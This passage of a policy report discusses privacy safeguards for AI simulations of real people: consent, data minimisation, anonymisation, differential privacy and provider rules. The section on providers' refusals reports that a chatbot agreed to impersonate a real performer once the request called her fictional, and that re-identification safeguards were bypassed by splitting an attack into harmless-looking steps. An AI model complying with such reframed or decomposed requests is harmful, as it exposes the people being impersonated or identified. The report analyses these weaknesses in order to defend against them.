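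Researchers who receive only a file of fixed answers can't ask the simulations new questions. They can see how a simulation answered the General Social Survey, but can't ask it about a local tax or have it describe the participant's childhood. This greatly limits profiling by outsiders and makes an audit log less important. The Stanford team still has the interviews, so it can ask the simulations anything its ethics approval allows.

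The file still needs protection. It contains each participant's demographic details and answers to well over 200 survey and personality questions, and far fewer answers can be enough to single someone out. It also includes a score for how accurately each person was simulated, which could help an attacker decide whose simulated answers to believe. The application process therefore has to keep out people who might try to identify participants. The drawback is that independent researchers can't rebuild the simulations from the interviews or test what questioning the agents would reveal.

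An audit log would be more useful for a commercial twin that stays in operation. The target could see that a client had asked about her health, and withdraw. But she would learn this only after the client had the answer, and the log wouldn't record questions asked of an unauthorised copy.

### The UK bill on digital twins

In *Personal Data (Digital Twin)* (September 2026), the Labour MP Chi Onwurah proposed a ban on making digital twins of people without their explicit consent. She is mainly concerned about platforms that model users from their purchases, friendships and viewing habits to predict their behaviour and target advertising. She also worries about toys and cameras that collect data on children from birth.

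Onwurah's provisional definition covers a digital replica or electronic representation of an individual that simulates "human appearance and/or cognitive performance" and has characteristics such as speech, personality, values or preferences. It could therefore cover a simulation that produces only text, which the American NO FAKES bill would not. Consent would have to meet the standard that British data protection law sets for sensitive data, and children under 13 could not consent. She suggests possible exemptions for educational research and for people who have died.

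The definition's breadth is also a weakness. A film recommendation system represents a user's preferences, but it is unclear whether predicting what she will watch counts as simulating her cognitive performance. If it does, much of the internet would need explicit consent, and users would probably click through the requests without reading them. If it doesn't, the bill wouldn't cover some of the advertising systems that prompted it. The definition would probably exclude a statistical persona, even one that matched only two nurses in a county, because such a persona doesn't represent a particular individual.

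The official title of the UK Parliament's *Personal Data (Digital Twins) Bill* (2026) describes its subject as software that uses personal data to model "the preferences or behaviours of a person". Onwurah introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets an MP propose a law in a short speech. As of September 10, Parliament's record listed a second reading for November 13. According to the tracking site Parallel Parliament, such bills are unlikely to get further without a high place on the day's agenda or unanimous support. The bill is therefore more important for the definition it proposes than for its chance of becoming law.

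### Whether consent should always be required

Philosophers disagree about how much consent should matter. Danaher and Sven Nyholm proposed five conditions for permissible digital duplicates. Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* lists them as consent, some positive value, transparency, harm mitigation and contextual integrity. Under these conditions, nobody may duplicate a person without authorisation.

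*Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people* (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026), a later paper whose 23 authors include Nyholm, sets out a more flexible framework based on harm and proportionality. Permission to use someone's information is one of four supporting values, alongside transparency, authenticity and appropriate access, and its weight can differ between fields such as medicine and entertainment. This could allow a historian to simulate a long-dead politician, but it also gives operators more scope to argue that their own project is harmless enough to go ahead without permission.

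A strict consent rule would hinder some of the research needed to protect people. To find out whether a chatbot reveals private facts when it plays a named person, a researcher has to give it real names. Volunteers could agree to this, but they may guard their privacy less than people who refuse, so the test could miss the people most at risk. Researchers studying abusive users would also have trouble getting permission from the people they most need to model.

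Journalists face a similar problem, because a reporter investigating a service like Grammarly's Expert Review has to make it produce comments under writers' names. A strict rule would make it illegal for the company to offer the service, but it might also make it illegal for the reporter to demonstrate the fault.

These examples support exemptions for particular purposes, with limits on what researchers and journalists may do with the results, but not an exemption for anything that someone calls research. The University of Zurich team considered its question important enough to justify secretly profiling Reddit users, but the forum's moderators disagreed. A research exemption could require an independent review, a reason why volunteers wouldn't be suitable, and deletion of the simulation afterwards. Journalism is harder to regulate this way, because requiring approval before publication would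 threaten press freedom. A public-interest defence would suit it better, because a court considers it after publication.

### Using less of the interview

Operators can also reduce the risk by keeping less data, and the Stanford results suggest that accuracy would drop only slightly. Park and colleagues removed 80 percent of the interview and had the model predict answers from the rest. In a separate test, they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary.

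| Material in the prompt | Answers matched | Share of the full interview's lead over five demographic facts |
|---|---|---|
| Full interview | 69.4% | 100% |
| Bullet-point summary | 68.7% | about 92% |
| Interview cut by 80% | 67.1% | about 74% |
| Five demographic facts | 60.4% | 0% |

The average transcript had about 6,500 words, so the shortened version would have had about 1,300. With the shortened version, the simulation got three or four fewer answers right out of 150. An operator who only needs a rough prediction therefore has little reason to keep two hours of someone's life story. A 24-minute interview might not work as well, because the researchers shortened a long conversation that had already covered many subjects.

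Shortening a transcript at random removes rarely mentioned details more reliably than central ones that come up often. Suppose each mention of a fact has an independent 20 percent chance of surviving the cut. A childhood accident mentioned once has an 80 percent chance of disappearing. If Orrell refers to his bus ten times, the chance that at least one mention survives is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89 percent. The shortened transcript would probably still reveal his job, though perhaps not his quarrel with the commissioners. An operator could protect him better by deleting the details most likely to identify him, but would first have to know which details those are.

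The summary removes the person's vocabulary, rhythm and jokes, so it offers little help to someone who wants to imitate them or compare their writing style with other texts. But it keeps the facts about them and makes those facts easier to use. The first stage of the attack by Lermen and colleagues turns a person's posts into this kind of summary, so an operator who leaks one saves an attacker that step.

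### Anonymising the text

Text anonymisation removes or changes identifying details while keeping the rest readable. Its simplest form, masking names and places, often failed in the tests by Wen and Li and by Staab and colleagues.

Masking does not remove a phrase like "a bus driver who fell out with the county after a flood", because it contains no name, date or exact place. A language model can find and rewrite such phrases better than a program that only recognises names, but Lermen and colleagues warn that the meaning of the rewritten text still holds some clues to the person's identity.

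People seem harder to re-identify from some documents than from others. Lermen and colleagues cite a study in which models identified many people from Wikipedia articles but had trouble with anonymised court decisions. This may be because the web contains much less about most people in court cases than about people with Wikipedia articles. If so, the same masking could protect Orrell better than a professor whose research is online.

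Lermen and colleagues suggest that anyone planning to publish a dataset could first test whether AI agents can identify the people in it. This would catch obvious failures, but later models might identify people whom the tested agents could not, and the publisher can't recall copies already released. The test also requires someone to attempt the identification it is meant to prevent, so it needs strict rules for handling any names found.

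Anonymisation does little to stop profiling by an operator who already knows whom the transcript describes. A company that builds a twin of a named customer still knows just as much about her after deleting her name from the prompt.

### Publishing only totals

An operator studying what a population thinks can publish only the totals of the twins' answers. This hides most individual answers, but comparing two totals can reveal one. Suppose 613 of 1,052 twins answer yes to a question. One participant then withdraws, and the operator publishes a new total of 612 yes answers from 1,051 twins. Anyone who knows who withdrew can work out that her twin said yes.

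Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee against this kind of disclosure. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and her colleagues introduced it in 2006. It requires a method of publishing results to give almost the same range of results, with almost the same probabilities, whatever any one person's record contains:

```
Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ]  ≤  e^ε · Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ]

M       the method, which adds random noise
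D, D′   any two datasets that differ in one person's record
S       any set of possible results
ε       epsilon, the limit on one person's influence
```

A smaller ε gives more privacy and requires more noise. For a count of yes answers, the usual method adds a random number with a standard deviation of √2/ε. The table applies this to one question put to 1,052 twins. Its third column assumes an observer who knows every other twin's answer and initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the target's twin said yes.

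| ε | e^ε | Highest probability the observer can reach | Typical noise in the count | Typical noise in the percentage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 52.5% | 14 people | 1.3 points |
| 1 | 2.72 | 73% | 1.4 people | 0.13 points |
| 5 | 148 | 99.3% | 0.3 people | 0.03 points |

At ε = 0.1, the observer learns almost nothing about the target, and the noise is slightly smaller than the ordinary sampling error in a survey of that size. At ε = 5, the observer could become nearly certain and the guarantee would still hold. A company's claim to use differential privacy therefore means little unless the company also states ε.

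Each further question weakens the privacy guarantee, because the values of ε add up. If the operator publishes totals for 150 questions and keeps the overall ε at 1, this method adds noise of about 212 people to each count. That is 20 percentage points for a panel of 1,052, but only 0.05 points for one of 400,000. More careful accounting can reduce the noise, but large panels will always have an advantage. Even for a single question at ε = 1, the noise would make a count for a group of two nurses nearly useless.

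Lermen and colleagues object that differential privacy was designed for structured databases, not for attacks on free text. This is a good reason to doubt that it would make a published transcript safe. When it is applied to published totals, however, its guarantee holds against any method of attack, including one that uses a language model, because it limits what the totals can reveal.

The same guarantee rules out a faithful twin of one person, because such a twin's answers must depend on her data and differential privacy limits that dependence. If the dataset contains only her transcript, the twin must answer almost the same way when someone else's transcript replaces it. With no other information, the twin could match her answer to a single yes-or-no question at most 52.5 percent of the time at ε = 0.1, and 73 percent at ε = 1. Splitting an ε of 1 equally across 150 questions would lower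 the limit to 50.2 percent for each, barely above chance.

Differential privacy can protect the people whose data an operator uses for fine-tuning. The operator limits how much each person's examples can change the model and adds noise during training, so the model learns how interviews generally relate to answers but little about any one participant. This doesn't protect a person whose transcript the operator later puts in the prompt. It also doesn't prevent conclusions about whole groups. If all the members of a congregation hold the same view, a correct total can expose each member's view.

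### Providers' rules and refusals

The companies that run language models can refuse requests or close accounts, which protects even people who don't know that someone is simulating them. Their written rules mostly concern deception. Google's policy of December 2024 prohibits deceiving people by impersonating someone, living or dead, without disclosure. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 prohibits using its models to convince people that they are communicating with a human when they aren't.

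OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits using a person's likeness without consent in ways that could confuse people about what is authentic. It also prohibits evaluating people to infer sensitive traits. Meta's terms for its downloadable Llama models prohibit impersonating someone without consent or a legal right, and inferring sensitive information about people without the right to do so. Companies revise these policies often, but none of these versions contained a general ban on having a model answer as a named person. Such a ban would also prevent satire, history lessons and rehearsals for difficult conversations.

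Refusals depend heavily on how a user phrases the request. Meta's chatbot Muse refused to play the performer Vanniall without her boundaries, then agreed when she called the character fictional. According to Lermen and colleagues, Li got past safeguards against re-identification by breaking the attack into smaller tasks that each looked harmless.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that providers can reliably detect such attacks, because their own attack consists of summarising profiles, searching for similar ones and ranking the results. A recruiter looking for suitable applicants might make the same requests. A provider that examines requests one at a time would have to block a great deal of ordinary work or let the attack through. Examining the whole sequence would reveal more, but an attacker could split the requests between companies or run some steps on a downloaded model. Closer monitoring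 would also mean that providers read more of their users' conversations, including private material about other people.

A model provider cannot tell from a transcript whether the participant consented to its use in a simulation or a former husband stole it. The provider could require proof of consent for detailed simulations of private people, but it would have to collect their names to check the proof, and users could still avoid the requirement by claiming that a real person is fictional.

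Forums and social networks can make attacks harder without having to judge anyone's intentions. Lermen and colleagues recommend limiting how quickly outsiders can retrieve user data, detecting automated copying and restricting bulk downloads. These measures would hinder attackers who search millions of profiles, and honest researchers too, but not a stalker who copies one person's posts by hand.

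### Letting a simulation decline to answer

None of the safeguards described so far prevents a model from making things up. An operator can reduce this by letting the simulation decline a question when the transcript gives no basis for an answer, and by showing which sentence in the transcript supports each answer it gives. In the Stanford study, a simulation that declined such questions would have left more than half of the survey blank, including some questions it would have answered correctly. That loss may be too great for a study of a population, but for a decision about one person, a blank is usually better than a guess attributed to that person.

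| Safeguard | Origins it can limit | Harm it reduces most | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent and withdrawal | Supplied, and what a model infers from it | Profiling | Unforeseen questions and answers already given |
| Fixed answers for approved researchers | Supplied, inferred | Profiling by outsiders | The operator can still question the simulation |
| Shorter transcripts | Supplied | Re-identification | Facts the person mentions often |
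| Bullet-point summaries | Supplied, but only the wording | Impersonation | The identifying facts remain |
| Text anonymisation | Supplied | Re-identification | Combinations of ordinary facts |
| Totals with differential privacy | Supplied, inferred | Re-identification | Conclusions about whole groups |
| Providers' rules and refusals | All four, if the provider recognises the request | Impersonation | Harmless-looking requests and downloaded models |
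| Letting a simulation decline | Invented, and weakly supported inferences | Profiling | Well-supported inferences that the target wanted to keep private |
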